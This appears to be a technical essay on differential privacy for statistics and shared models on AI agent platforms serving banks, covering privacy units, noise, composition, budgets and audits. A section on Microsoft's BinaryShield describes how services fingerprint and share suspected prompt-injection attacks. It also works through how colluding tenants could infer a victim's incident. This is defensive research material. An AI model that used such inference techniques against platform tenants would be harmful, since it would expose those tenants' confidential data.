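| Privacy unit | Most it can change the total | 95% of published totals fall within | Effect |
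|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 flag | 3 of 8,200 | B's incident is plain to see |
| One applicant | 30 flags | 90 of 8,200 | B's incident is plain to see |
| One tenant | 10,000 flags | 30,000 of 8,200 | B is hidden, but the total is useless |

If the operator adds only enough noise to protect single actions, bank A can subtract its own 1,000 flags and get an upper limit for B of 7,200, give or take three. B's 6,000 flags are as visible as they were without noise. The operator could truthfully advertise ε = 1, because nobody can tell whether any one action was flagged, but privacy loss adds up over actions. B's incident added 4,680 flags, so the guarantee for the whole incident is ε = 4,680.

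Webb and colleagues describe the same dilemma for business statistics. Disneyland Resort has about 36,000 employees in Orange County, California. Adding only enough noise to hide one employee would leave the resort's figures far too precise, but the noise needed to hide the whole resort would make the regional statistics meaningless.

A guarantee for all of B's data also covers each applicant in it, because changing one applicant's records is one way of changing that data. Kale requires operators to name the unit they protect but leaves open whether the default should be a tenant, a user or a session, partly because protecting whole tenants may be too coarse to protect the individual users within them. For published statistics, this concern seems misplaced except for people who deal with several banks. If an applicant has records at three banks, the guarantee for that person weakens from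 ε = 1 to ε = 3.

An advertised ε therefore means little unless the company also names the unit. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) surveyed 140 configurations in commercial and government use and found that ε ranges more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies don't disclose enough about their settings.

### Noise for an average of tenants' rates

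The flag total is a poor choice for tenant-level protection because one bank can change it by a large amount. An unweighted mean of the banks' anomaly rates works better because each bank has the same limited influence on it, no matter how many actions its agents take.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, the most that one tenant can change the result. Suppose the operator counts any rate above 5% as 5%. If one tenant's rate changes from 0% to 5%, the mean of n rates changes by

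Δ = 0.05 / n

The operator then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. Its scale b sets how widely the noise spreads, and the probability density of a noise value z is

(1 / 2b) × e^(−|z| / b)

To get ε-differential privacy, the operator sets b = Δ/ε. Changing one tenant's data moves the center of the distribution by at most Δ, so the density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε. With Laplace noise, this bound holds for every possible value, so δ is 0.

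At ε = 1, the noise scale is 0.05/n, or 1 percentage point for five banks. With a true mean of 0.74%, the published figure would fall between −2.3% and 3.7% in 95% of cases and would be negative nearly a quarter of the time. The incident raised the mean by only 0.31 points, so nobody could detect it in the published figure, and a mean for only five banks isn't useful with this guarantee.

| Tenants | Noise scale at ε = 1 | 95% margin of error |
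|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 25 | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 50 | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 200 | 0.025 points | 0.075 points |
| 1,000 | 0.005 points | 0.015 points |

With 200 tenants and a true mean of 0.44%, the published figure would usually fall between 0.37% and 0.51%. That is accurate enough for a bank to check whether its own rate is normal. Kale's sample minimum of 25 tenants would not be enough, because the margin of error would exceed the mean.

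The noise protects B even if every other tenant works for the attacker. To isolate B's rate, the attacker would multiply the published mean by n and subtract the other rates, which also multiplies the noise by n. The noise in the resulting estimate has a scale of 5 points, whether the cohort has five members or 1,000. An attacker using the four planted tenants that revealed B's exact figures would learn almost nothing from this release.

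For the same reason, nobody can detect the first victim of an attack from the mean. An incident like B's adds 1.56 points to one bank's rate, but the noise in the sum of all the rates has a 95% margin of 15 points. About ten banks would need to have such an incident before the effect stood out from the noise. That can't happen in a cohort of five, but in a cohort of 200 it would take only 5% of the banks.

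An operator that mainly wants to detect attacks could instead publish the number of tenants whose rate exceeded 1%. One tenant can change that number by at most one, so the margin at ε = 1 is three tenants, and an attack on four banks would stand out. Readers wouldn't learn how severe the attacks were, but they would know sooner that one was spreading.

### The bias from capping rates

The 5% cap limits the noise, but it also lowers the mean when any tenant's rate exceeds 5%. Suppose 190 of 200 tenants have a rate of 0.44%, and ten have a severe incident and a rate of 12%. The true mean is 1.02%. The operator counts each of the ten as 5%, so the mean before noise is 0.67%.

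| Cap on each rate | Noise scale, 200 tenants | Mean before noise | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 points | 0.47% | 0.55 points |
| 2% | 0.01 points | 0.52% | 0.50 points |
| 5% | 0.025 points | 0.67% | 0.35 points |
| 15% | 0.075 points | 1.02% | None |

Noise is as likely to raise the figure as to lower it, and its effect shrinks as more tenants join. Capping can only lower the figure, and a larger cohort doesn't help if the same share of tenants exceeds the cap. The distortion from capping is greatest during a serious attack, when other banks most need an accurate figure. In this example, a cap of 15% gives the best result even though it triples the noise. In a quiet week, when no rate comes near 2%, a cap of 2% would be better.

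The operator can't choose the cap by looking at the week's data. A cap set at the highest rate in the cohort, for example, would reveal that rate. The operator has to base the cap on earlier public figures or on a general view of what counts as severe.

Replacing negative results with zero biases the mean in the other direction. It doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but the five banks' published mean would average 0.98% instead of the true 0.74%.

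### Who adds the noise

These figures assume the central model, in which the operator collects the true rates and adds noise once. This model gives the most accurate result, but the operator still sees B's true rate of 2.0%.

In the local model, each tenant adds noise before sending its rate. B has to hide its whole rate, which could be anything from 0% to 5%, so its noise has a scale of 5 points. B might report −3% or 7%. Averaging the reports cancels some of this noise, but what remains is much larger than the noise in the central model. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the variance of such a mean. If all n tenants add noise of the same scale, the mean's typical error is √n times that of the central model.

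In the distributed model, each tenant adds a small share of the noise, and the shares add up to the amount the operator would have added. Each share is too small to protect a tenant by itself, so a cryptographic protocol hides the individual reports.

| Who adds the noise | Typical error, 5 banks | Typical error, 200 tenants | Whom tenants have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 1.4 points | 0.035 points | The operator |
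| The tenants jointly | About 1.4 points | About 0.035 points | Enough of the other tenants |
| Each tenant alone | 3.2 points | 0.5 points | Nobody |

With 200 tenants, the local model's error is larger than the true mean of 0.44%. Matching the central model's accuracy would take 40,000 tenants, so the local model is impractical for this statistic on a business platform.

The distributed model is the best fit for companies that don't trust the operator, but its protection weakens if tenants collude. Kale argues correctly that even if everyone else in a cohort works for the attacker, the target's own share of noise still prevents an exact answer, but that share may be small. If the shares follow a normal distribution and four of the five banks subtract theirs, the remaining noise is 45% of the intended size. With 199 of 200 tenants colluding, it is 7%. Tenants can allow for some collusion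 by adding larger shares, which makes the result less accurate. For full protection against all the others, each tenant would have to add the full amount of noise itself, as in the local model.

The same noise can also have two values of ε, depending on what an observer sees. Google uses reports to find new words for Gboard, its phone keyboard. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, these reports have a local ε of 10, which corresponds to a central ε of 0.32. The central figure applies to someone who sees only the combined result. It depends on mixing many reports, so five banks couldn't expect such an improvement. Both figures describe the protection for a single word, not for everything a person types.

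Tenants might want to choose their own noise levels, as KYA's customers can choose stricter risk weights. Bassily and colleagues find that this works badly because each participant benefits fully from its own noise but shares the loss of accuracy with everyone. In their example with three identical participants, each chooses an ε of about 0.76, while a planner minimizing their combined loss of privacy and accuracy would choose 1.10. The variance of the result is 1.48 with the participants' choices and 0.89 with the planner's. A participant's own data has a variance of 1, so the pooled estimate with self-chosen noise is less accurate than what each participant would have without pooling.

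The example holds membership fixed. In the model, all three would be better off staying out, even with the planner's choice, once their privacy loss is counted. In the general analysis, setting one noise level centrally and letting participants decide whether to join recovers most of the lost benefit. For a platform, this favors publishing a single ε for the whole cohort.

### Microsoft's fingerprints of suspected attacks

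Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, apply the local model to something closer to an agent's log. Their system, developed at Microsoft, lets separate AI services warn one another about prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tricks a model into following the attacker's instructions. The services can't share the suspicious prompts themselves, so each one turns them into fingerprints:

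1. Software replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders.
2. A model converts the text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so paraphrases get similar lists.
3. The system keeps only the sign of each number, which leaves a string of bits.
4. It flips each bit at random with probability 1/(1 + e^α), where α is the privacy setting for one bit.
5. The service sends the result to the others, which search their logs for fingerprints that differ from it in no more than a set number of bits.

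At α = 2, the system recognized paraphrased attacks with an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprinting method. In a log of 100,000 entries, mostly ordinary chats, the closest match was correct for 79.2% of attacks, versus 85.3% for an unprotected version. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so the tests don't show how well the system would follow a real attacker who changes tactics.

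The privacy claim needs more caution than the accuracy results. At α = 2, each bit has an 88% chance of staying the same, so about 92 of the 768 bits in a fingerprint from the noise tests would flip. Privacy loss adds up over the bits that differ between two prompts. Two unrelated prompts differ in about half their bits, which gives ε ≈ 768, and the worst case, where every bit differs, is 1,536. The table above stops at ε = 10 because the guarantee is already meaningless there.

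An observer who wants to know which of two texts produced a fingerprint can compute the original fingerprint of each text and pick the closer match. Even if the two originals differ in only 20 bits, this guess would be wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts. A competitor could use this method to test a suspicion about which document B's agents had been reading.

*The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025) adds that local guarantees for separate attributes can fail when the attributes are related. All the bits of a fingerprint come from the same text, so an observer can use some of them to correct others. The limit of 1,536 already accounts for this, but the single-bit α of 2 does not.

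Reducing α enough to protect the whole fingerprint would make it useless, because other services can't recognize an attack unless the fingerprint reveals roughly the attack's content. For a total of ε = 1 over 768 bits, α would have to be about 0.0013, and nearly half the bits would flip. Gill and colleagues found that even at α = 0.1, the closest match was never the right one.

The prompt's privacy therefore depends mainly on removing names first and on how hard it is to turn a fingerprint back into text. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the removal can miss personal details and that they didn't test how well fingerprints resist reconstruction. They don't recommend a particular value of α.

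The system also sends some information without noise, such as the tools the service used and its geographical region. Gill and colleagues consider this metadata safe because it contains no sensitive data. That may be reasonable for their main example, two services of one company, but their appendix also proposes using the system between two independent companies that share a cloud provider. If B is the only eastern consumer lender with a sanctions-lookup tool, a fingerprint with that region and tool identifies B as the victim, whatever the value of α. The receiving services also report how many matches they found, again without noise. If D reports two matches, the sender learns that D has probably seen the same attack.

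### What a sector's figures reveal about its members

Noise hides one tenant's contribution but is designed to preserve facts about the whole group, such as a higher risk at banks whose agents read uploaded documents. Suppose 40 of a platform's 200 banks use such agents, 36 of those 40 had an incident, and the operator publishes the incident count for that group with a margin of three. Anyone who knows that a particular bank is one of the 40 can estimate the probability that it had an incident at about 90%.

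Near and Darais give the standard reply that any resulting harm could have happened even without your data. The reply holds here, because without B the result would have been 35 of 39 banks, also about 90%.

The reply is less convincing for a group of tenants that decide together. If all 40 banks had stayed out, nobody would have known how common the incidents were. A trade association that negotiates for its members should ask which facts about the sector the operator will publish, because choosing ε does not determine that.

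It also fails for companies with the same owner. If a banking group runs three subsidiaries as separate tenants and could withdraw all three, the guarantee for the group is only ε = 3. An attacker's maximum detection rate at 1% false positives then rises from 2.7% to 20%. An operator can avoid this by treating the whole group as one privacy unit.

An independent tenant's data can also reveal information about another tenant. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) gives the example of Ada and her son Byron, who both join a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect her son's, so both of their answers contain information about her. Changing Ada's answer can affect the result only by the amount ε allows, but changing her actual health status could affect it by twice as much, because Byron's answer might change as well.

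Banks B and D would be in a similar position if the same integrator had set up their agents. An attack that worked on one would probably work on the other, so D's figures would contain information about B's incident. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that differential privacy limits the effect of the data B supplies, not everything a reader can infer about B. They cite the computer scientist Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets from you, which the guarantee covers, and secrets about you, which it doesn't.

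Researchers have argued over whether this is a flaw. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) cites several studies in which researchers consider the protection insufficient when entries are related, and lists alternative definitions meant to account for this. Tschantz and colleagues respond that the mathematics never required independent data, and that the critics want a stronger guarantee than the definition provides. The existing guarantee is the right one for a bank deciding whether to join, because it limits how much joining adds to the bank's risk, but competitors could still find out about the bank's incident.

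The standard reply also assumes that B's data reaches readers only through the noisy release. Suppose the operator publishes a noisy mean but also reads B's true counts and recommends stricter sanctions checks that week. The recommendation wouldn't have gone out without B's data, so the noise in the mean doesn't protect B from what other banks infer from the recommendation. The operator could avoid this by basing its recommendations only on the noisy figures. As Bassily and colleagues note, further calculations on a differentially private result can't weaken its privacy guarantee.

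## Repeated releases, uneven tenants and testing the guarantee

With ε = 1 and 200 tenants, the noisy mean of the anomaly rates had a 95% margin of 0.075 percentage points for a single release. A platform that publishes every week gives readers 52 noisy figures a year that all depend on bank B. Averaging them cancels much of the noise, so the operator has to add more to each.

### A yearly budget split over 52 weeks

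Composition is the way privacy loss accumulates over several releases. In the simplest rule, the epsilons add up. If the operator wants ε = 1 for a tenant's whole year, each weekly mean gets 1/52. One tenant can change the mean by 0.025 points, so the Laplace noise needs a scale of

b = 0.025 / (1/52) = 0.025 × 52 = 1.3 points

The 95% margin is then 3.9 points, around a true mean of 0.44%.

Adding epsilons assumes the worst possible outcome every week. Gaussian noise, which follows the normal distribution, allows tighter accounting if the operator accepts a small δ. Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, use a measure of privacy loss called ρ. For a figure that one tenant can change by Δ and noise with standard deviation σ, each release costs

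ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

These costs also add up over releases. Khavkin and Toch, in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, give a formula for converting the total back:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the total ρ for the year is about 0.0175. Setting 52 releases equal to that total gives

σ = 0.025 × √(52 / (2 × 0.0175)) = 0.96 points

The published mean would be negative about a third of the time. The conversion formula slightly overestimates σ, but an exact calculation still gives about 0.76 points, which is larger than the mean.

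Laplace noise grows in proportion to the number of releases, while Gaussian noise grows with the square root of that number. Gaussian noise starts out larger, so by these formulas it becomes the better choice only above about 14 releases a year.

Kale works through the same problem for a shared model. In each of 100 training rounds, the coordinator picks 25 of 250 tenants at random. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1.1 times the largest allowed update, the privacy loss adds up to ε = 7.5 over the 100 rounds. Raising the multiplier to 1.5 lowers ε to 4.4, and raising it to 2.0 lowers ε to 2.9, just within the sample budget of 3. Kale proposes stopping training when the budget runs out, unless the task receives a new authorization.

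Those figures hold only if selection is random and an attacker doesn't know whether B took part in a given round. But Kale also wants tenants to be able to check who took part. If that check reveals the participants and B was in 10 of the 100 rounds, the conversion formula gives ε = 9.6 for B instead of 2.9. An operator that publishes its participant lists should calculate the budget without assuming that participation is secret.

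### Fewer releases, more tenants or a renewed budget

| Schedule | Tenants | Guarantee for a tenant's whole year | Standard deviation of each mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 200 | ε = 1 | 0.96 points |
| Monthly | 200 | ε = 1 | 0.42 points |
| Quarterly | 200 | ε = 1 | 0.14 points |
| Weekly | 5,500 | ε = 1 | 0.035 points |
| Weekly, with a budget that renews | 200 | Up to ε = 52 | 0.035 points |

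Quarterly means are accurate enough to show a large change in the sector, but they arrive up to 13 weeks after an attack begins. Weekly means for 5,500 tenants would be accurate and prompt, but few business platforms have that many customers in one industry.

Rotating the same tenants, so that each contributes in only a few weeks, doesn't reduce the noise. If each of the 200 tenants contributed once a year, B could use its whole budget in one week, but each mean would cover only about four tenants, so the Laplace noise would again have a scale of 1.3 points. Rotation helps only if the platform keeps finding new tenants to replace those that have used up their budgets.

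The last row of the table gives every week its own ε of 1, which changes the privacy unit from a tenant to one week of a tenant's data. *DPolicy* (Küchler, Viand and colleagues, 2025) points out that organizations renewing budgets implicitly assume nobody can easily link a contributor's data from one period to the next. A bank's agents do much the same work every week, so this assumption is weak for tenants.

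A privacy guarantee can be much weaker over a month than over a day. In its page-view statistics, Wikimedia protects one user's views for one day with ε = 0.8. Küchler and colleagues calculate that the same releases guarantee only ε = 41.94 for a user's whole month, because the calculation has to assume that the user reaches the daily limit of 10 page views every day. If Wikimedia also counted no more than 70 views per user per month, the monthly figure would fall to 6.72 with little loss of accuracy.

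For bank B, a weekly renewed budget protects an incident that starts and ends within one week. If the incident continues over a weekend into the next week, the guarantee weakens to ε = 2. Lasting facts about B get much less protection. An attacker who knows every other tenant's rates can subtract them to estimate B's rate. This estimate has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in any one week, but only 1 point after averaging a year of releases. The attacker still couldn't find the week of B's incident, but could easily tell a bank whose rate is always 5% from one whose rate is always 0.44%.

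### Early warnings and running totals

A renewed budget is the best of these options for early warning, particularly if the operator publishes the number of tenants whose rate exceeds 1%. With ε = 1 each week, that count has a margin of three tenants. If ε = 1 had to last all year, the standard deviation would be 39 tenants out of 200.

An operator that wants to protect a tenant's whole year can publish an alarm instead of a count, using a method Khavkin and Toch list called the sparse vector technique. Each week, the operator compares the number of affected tenants with a threshold, adding noise to both, and announces only whether the count was above it. The total privacy loss up to and including the first alarm is ε = 1, however many weeks that takes, because one random shift of the threshold hides B's effect on every week without an alarm.

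With the standard noise settings, the threshold has to be about 26 tenants above the normal count to keep the chance of a false alarm in a year below 5%. An attack on about 37 of the 200 banks would then set off the alarm 95% of the time. With weekly noisy counts under the same yearly guarantee, an attack would have to hit about 180 banks to be detected that reliably. The alarm is useful for widespread attacks but would miss one that hits five or ten banks. After each alarm, the operator has to use more of the budget to restart it.

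Operators may also want a running total, such as the number of incidents so far this year. Suppose the privacy unit is one bank's data for one week, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5.3 protects a single weekly count. Adding 47 of these noisy counts also adds their noise, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 37.

Tree-based methods reduce this by adding noise to the totals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks. The total for 47 weeks is then the sum of only five noisy block totals, because 47 = 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1. Each week belongs to as many as six blocks, so each block total needs √6 times as much noise, which gives a standard deviation of 13. The noise in the 47-week total has a standard deviation of √5 × 13, or 29.

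That gain is modest, but it grows with the number of periods. For hourly counts over most of a year, the tree cuts the standard deviation from 484 to 72, although the guarantee then covers just one hour of a bank's data. If the operator wants to protect a bank's whole year, the tree increases the error, because the bank's data can change every block. Trees also aren't suited to early warning, because a running total hides a sudden rise among earlier counts, and each week's count is noisier than it would be without the tree.

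### Tenants of very different sizes

An unweighted mean of rates gives every tenant the same influence, unlike a total. But some uses require totals. For example, an operator planning capacity needs to know the total number of actions.

Suppose one tenant takes 10 million actions a week and the other 199 take 20,000 each, for a total of 13.98 million. Protecting the large tenant at ε = 1 would require Laplace noise with a scale of at least 10 million, which makes the total useless. If the operator instead counts at most 20,000 actions per tenant, the noise is small, but the total before noise is 4 million, which is 71% too low.

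Business statisticians have the same problem with payrolls. Seeman and colleagues propose per-record differential privacy, in which the guarantee depends on the size of the record. The publisher announces a rule that gives the maximum privacy loss for each record size. Each company can look up its own loss, but the publisher keeps the individual losses secret because they would reveal the companies' sizes.

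Their method splits a large record into pieces and adds enough noise to hide one piece. A record split into k pieces has a privacy loss of

k² × ρ

If the limit is 50 employees per piece, a company with 150 employees becomes three pieces and has nine times the privacy loss of a company with 50, because the loss grows with the square of the number of pieces. The gap grows from mild to severe as company sizes diverge. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with pieces of 10 employees, in which a company with 10,000 employees has a million times the loss of one with five.

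On the platform with one giant tenant, that tenant's record would split into 500 pieces of 20,000 actions each. If the small tenants get ε = 1 with Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of the total is about 107,000 actions, or 0.8% of the true figure. The small tenants are well protected and the total is accurate, but an attacker who knows the small tenants' combined total can estimate the large tenant's 10 million actions to within about 2%.

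Finley and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Census Bureau, designed methods in which the loss grows much more slowly, in the best case with the logarithm of a record's influence. One type changes the scale of the figures before adding noise. On a logarithmic scale, for example, the step from 10 million to 11 million is as small as the step from 10,000 to 11,000. The other type adds noise that is more often very large. Large companies get a weaker guarantee than small ones, but it isn't meaningless.

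The usual justification is that large companies expect less confidentiality because many already publish figures about themselves. That is reasonable for payrolls but not for anomaly rates, which banks rarely publish. The largest bank may also interest competitors and attackers the most.

Webb and colleagues object that policymakers would find it hard to defend giving some companies strictly weaker protection than others. They assume that everyone knows a large company is in the data, so they try only to keep its exact figures uncertain. Their preferred version compares values by their square roots. Suppose readers should have difficulty distinguishing any two values whose square roots differ by 10 or less:

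| Tenant's true count | Range of values that readers can't easily tell apart | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 actions | 17,300 to 22,900 | About 14% |
| 10 million actions | 9.94 to 10.06 million | About 0.6% |

The uncertainty is greater in percentage terms for small tenants and in absolute numbers for large ones. The method hides a company's exact size well but is less effective at hiding an incident. B's flags rose from 1,320 to 6,000. The square roots of those numbers differ by 41, so the range would have to be about four times as wide to cover the rise. The method also doesn't suit tenants that want to hide that they are customers.

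A platform can avoid these compromises for most purposes. Counts of affected tenants and unweighted means are enough to warn banks about an attack. An operator that needs total actions for capacity planning can use the total internally without releasing it.

### Several products using the same data

An operator may publish a dashboard, train a shared detector and sell an industry report, each with its own ε. Someone with access to all three can combine what they reveal. In an example from Küchler and colleagues, a person is in the training data of both of two models or of neither. If separate attacks on each model make it 75% likely that the person is in the data, the two results together make it 90% likely.

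If the operator set one budget for everything, a budget large enough for training a model would be far too large for a simple count, and the operator could use all of it on one sensitive subject. *DPolicy* describes a system that enforces several limits at once. Each limit specifies which releases count toward it, what it protects and how much privacy loss it allows. The operator can publish something only if the release stays within every limit that applies.

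For the banks, an operator could set limits such as these:

| Releases that count | Protected unit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| All published statistics | A tenant's whole year | ε = 1 |
| All published statistics and shared models | A tenant's whole year | ε = 3 |
| Anything based on sanctions flags | A tenant's whole year | ε = 0.5 |
| All published statistics | A tenant's month | ε = 0.3 |

The last limit stops the operator from spending most of the year's budget on one month, such as the month of an incident.

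Küchler and colleagues tested their system, DPolicy, in a simulation of 20 weekly rounds, each with about 500 data requests. They compared it with Cohere, which enforces a single overall privacy budget. When that budget was large, Cohere allowed more privacy loss than intended in some months and for the most sensitive categories of data. DPolicy stayed within the limits but sometimes approved fewer useful requests.

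The limits work only if staff label each release correctly. Some would also be harder to justify if attacks improved. Küchler and colleagues allow larger budgets for models that outsiders can only query, because the strongest known attacks on such models fall well short of the theoretical worst case.

No operator can enforce limits on what others publish. If B also reports to an industry exchange, the exchange's releases add to B's total privacy loss. If both publishers use differential privacy, disclose their epsilons and protect the same unit, B can at least add the two epsilons.

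### Budgets in real deployments

Khavkin and Toch found a median ε of 2.7 in commercial deployments, 5.8 in government and nonprofit deployments, and 0.1 in academic research. Their examples include Apple's selection of key photos, with ε = 1, and next-word prediction in Google's English keyboard, with ε = 4.79. In data released during the COVID-19 pandemic, Google used ε = 2.19 for vaccination searches and 2.64 for people's movements.

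These numbers are hard to compare because Khavkin and Toch converted ε to a daily figure where they could for data collected over time, but left one-time releases such as a census unchanged. A median that mixes the two doesn't describe any single guarantee. If a company released data about the same people every day at ε = 2.7, simple addition would give a total of about 985 for a year.

Researchers have also shown that the choice of privacy unit can undermine real systems. According to Küchler and colleagues, one team extracted sensitive information from Apple's data collection by using repeated observations of the same person. Another found that mistaken assumptions about the unit had made a Google release of location data seem safer than it was.

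The examples above protect people's data, so they are a poor guide for companies. Kale's illustrative configuration does protect a tenant, with ε = 3 and a δ of one in a million over a whole training task. A bank choosing a platform should look for a disclosure that states both the unit protected and the period covered, such as "ε = 1 for everything we publish about a tenant in a year".

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

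A tenant doesn't have to take the operator's epsilon on trust. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can do, so an attack that does better proves that the guarantee is false. D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026), in *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, describe a test that an operator or outside auditor could adapt as follows:

1. Create two simulated cohorts that differ only in one tenant's data.
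2. Run the operator's software many times on each.
3. Use these results to choose the rule that best tells the two cohorts apart.
4. Run the software again and count how often the rule is right and wrong.
5. Convert the error rates into a lower bound on ε.

The second set of runs matters because a rule chosen to fit one set of random results will look better on those results than it really is. Rearranging the limit on membership tests, with TPR as the true-positive rate and FPR as the false-positive rate, gives

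ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Swapping the two cohorts sometimes gives a higher bound. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate.

Suppose the operator claims ε = 1 for a single mean of 200 tenants' rates. The software caps each rate at 5%, but a programmer has calculated the noise for a cap of 1%, so there is only a fifth as much noise as there should be. The auditor sets one tenant's rate to 5% in one cohort and 0% in the other, then runs the software 10,000 times on each. The rule is to guess "5%" whenever the published mean is at least as high as the true mean of the first cohort. On average, the results would be:

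| | Correct software | Software with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses of "5%" when the rate was 5% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Guesses of "5%" when the rate was 0% | 1,839 | 34 |
| ε calculated from these rates | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Lower bound with 95% confidence | 0.94 | 4.6 |

The second column disproves the claim. The first is consistent with it.

The auditor needs simulations because there are too few live releases. *UniAud* (2025) explains that the number of observations limits the ε an audit can show, even if every guess is correct. With 26 weekly releases that include a target and 26 that don't, a perfect attack would prove only that ε is at least 1.9. With 1,000 runs of each kind, it would prove that ε is at least 5.6.

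### When an attack fails

A failed attack may only mean that the auditor chose a weak one. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) demonstrated this at Meta by testing eight attacks on one system. The system creates artificial text that resembles users' private text. A server proposes candidate texts, the ones most similar to each user's data receive votes, and the server receives only the noisy totals. The theoretical guarantee for each user was ε = 1.695.

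| Attack | Highest lower bound on ε, in two datasets |
|---|---|
| The server uses its normal candidates | 0.27 and 0.25 |
| The server adds paraphrases of the target's text | 0.56 and 0.68 |
| The target is an invented user with random text, and the server adds similar text | 1.11 and 1.09 |

An auditor who had tried only the first attack would have measured less than a quarter of the leakage that the strongest one revealed. Even with a million runs for each case, the strongest attack left a gap between 1.11 and 1.695, which could mean that the system leaks less than the theory allows or that a better attack exists.

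The results also show that targeting a realistic user gives a better idea of what an attacker would probably learn about ordinary people, while targeting an extreme one tests the guarantee more strictly. An auditor of agent metrics should therefore simulate both a typical bank with a bad week and a tenant with the highest rate the software counts. The auditor should also include planted tenants, which the outside audit of Clio's finished clusters couldn't test.

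D'Silva and colleagues tested PrivDPR, a published method for releasing an artificial network that resembles a real one, such as a network of friends, without revealing whether any one person is in it. They found a violation of its privacy guarantee that ordinary attacks can miss. In every pair of networks they tested, the measured lower bound on ε was higher than the value that PrivDPR's designers had claimed. Detection depended on which feature of the released networks they compared, so they recommend checking many features. An auditor of a dashboard should likewise check the rates, the counts, the alert thresholds and any missing figures.

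### Finding errors in the software

An audit that examines only outputs can show that something is wrong, but not where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that also looks inside the software. It runs a program on one dataset and records the result of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one record, but forces those steps to give the same results as before. Any other part of the program that still behaves differently must be using private data without protection. The audit also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step changed by more than the program assumed they could.

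They audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. There may be more, since they stopped at the first error in each program they examined. Their method needs access to the source code and a pair of datasets that triggers the error.

On an agent platform, the method would catch an operator that sets the cap on anomaly rates from that week's data. If the auditor raises one tenant's rate from 5% to 12% and the cap changes, the software has used that tenant's figure before adding any noise. Repeated tests of the published means might take much longer to reveal the same error, especially if the cap changes only during a serious incident.
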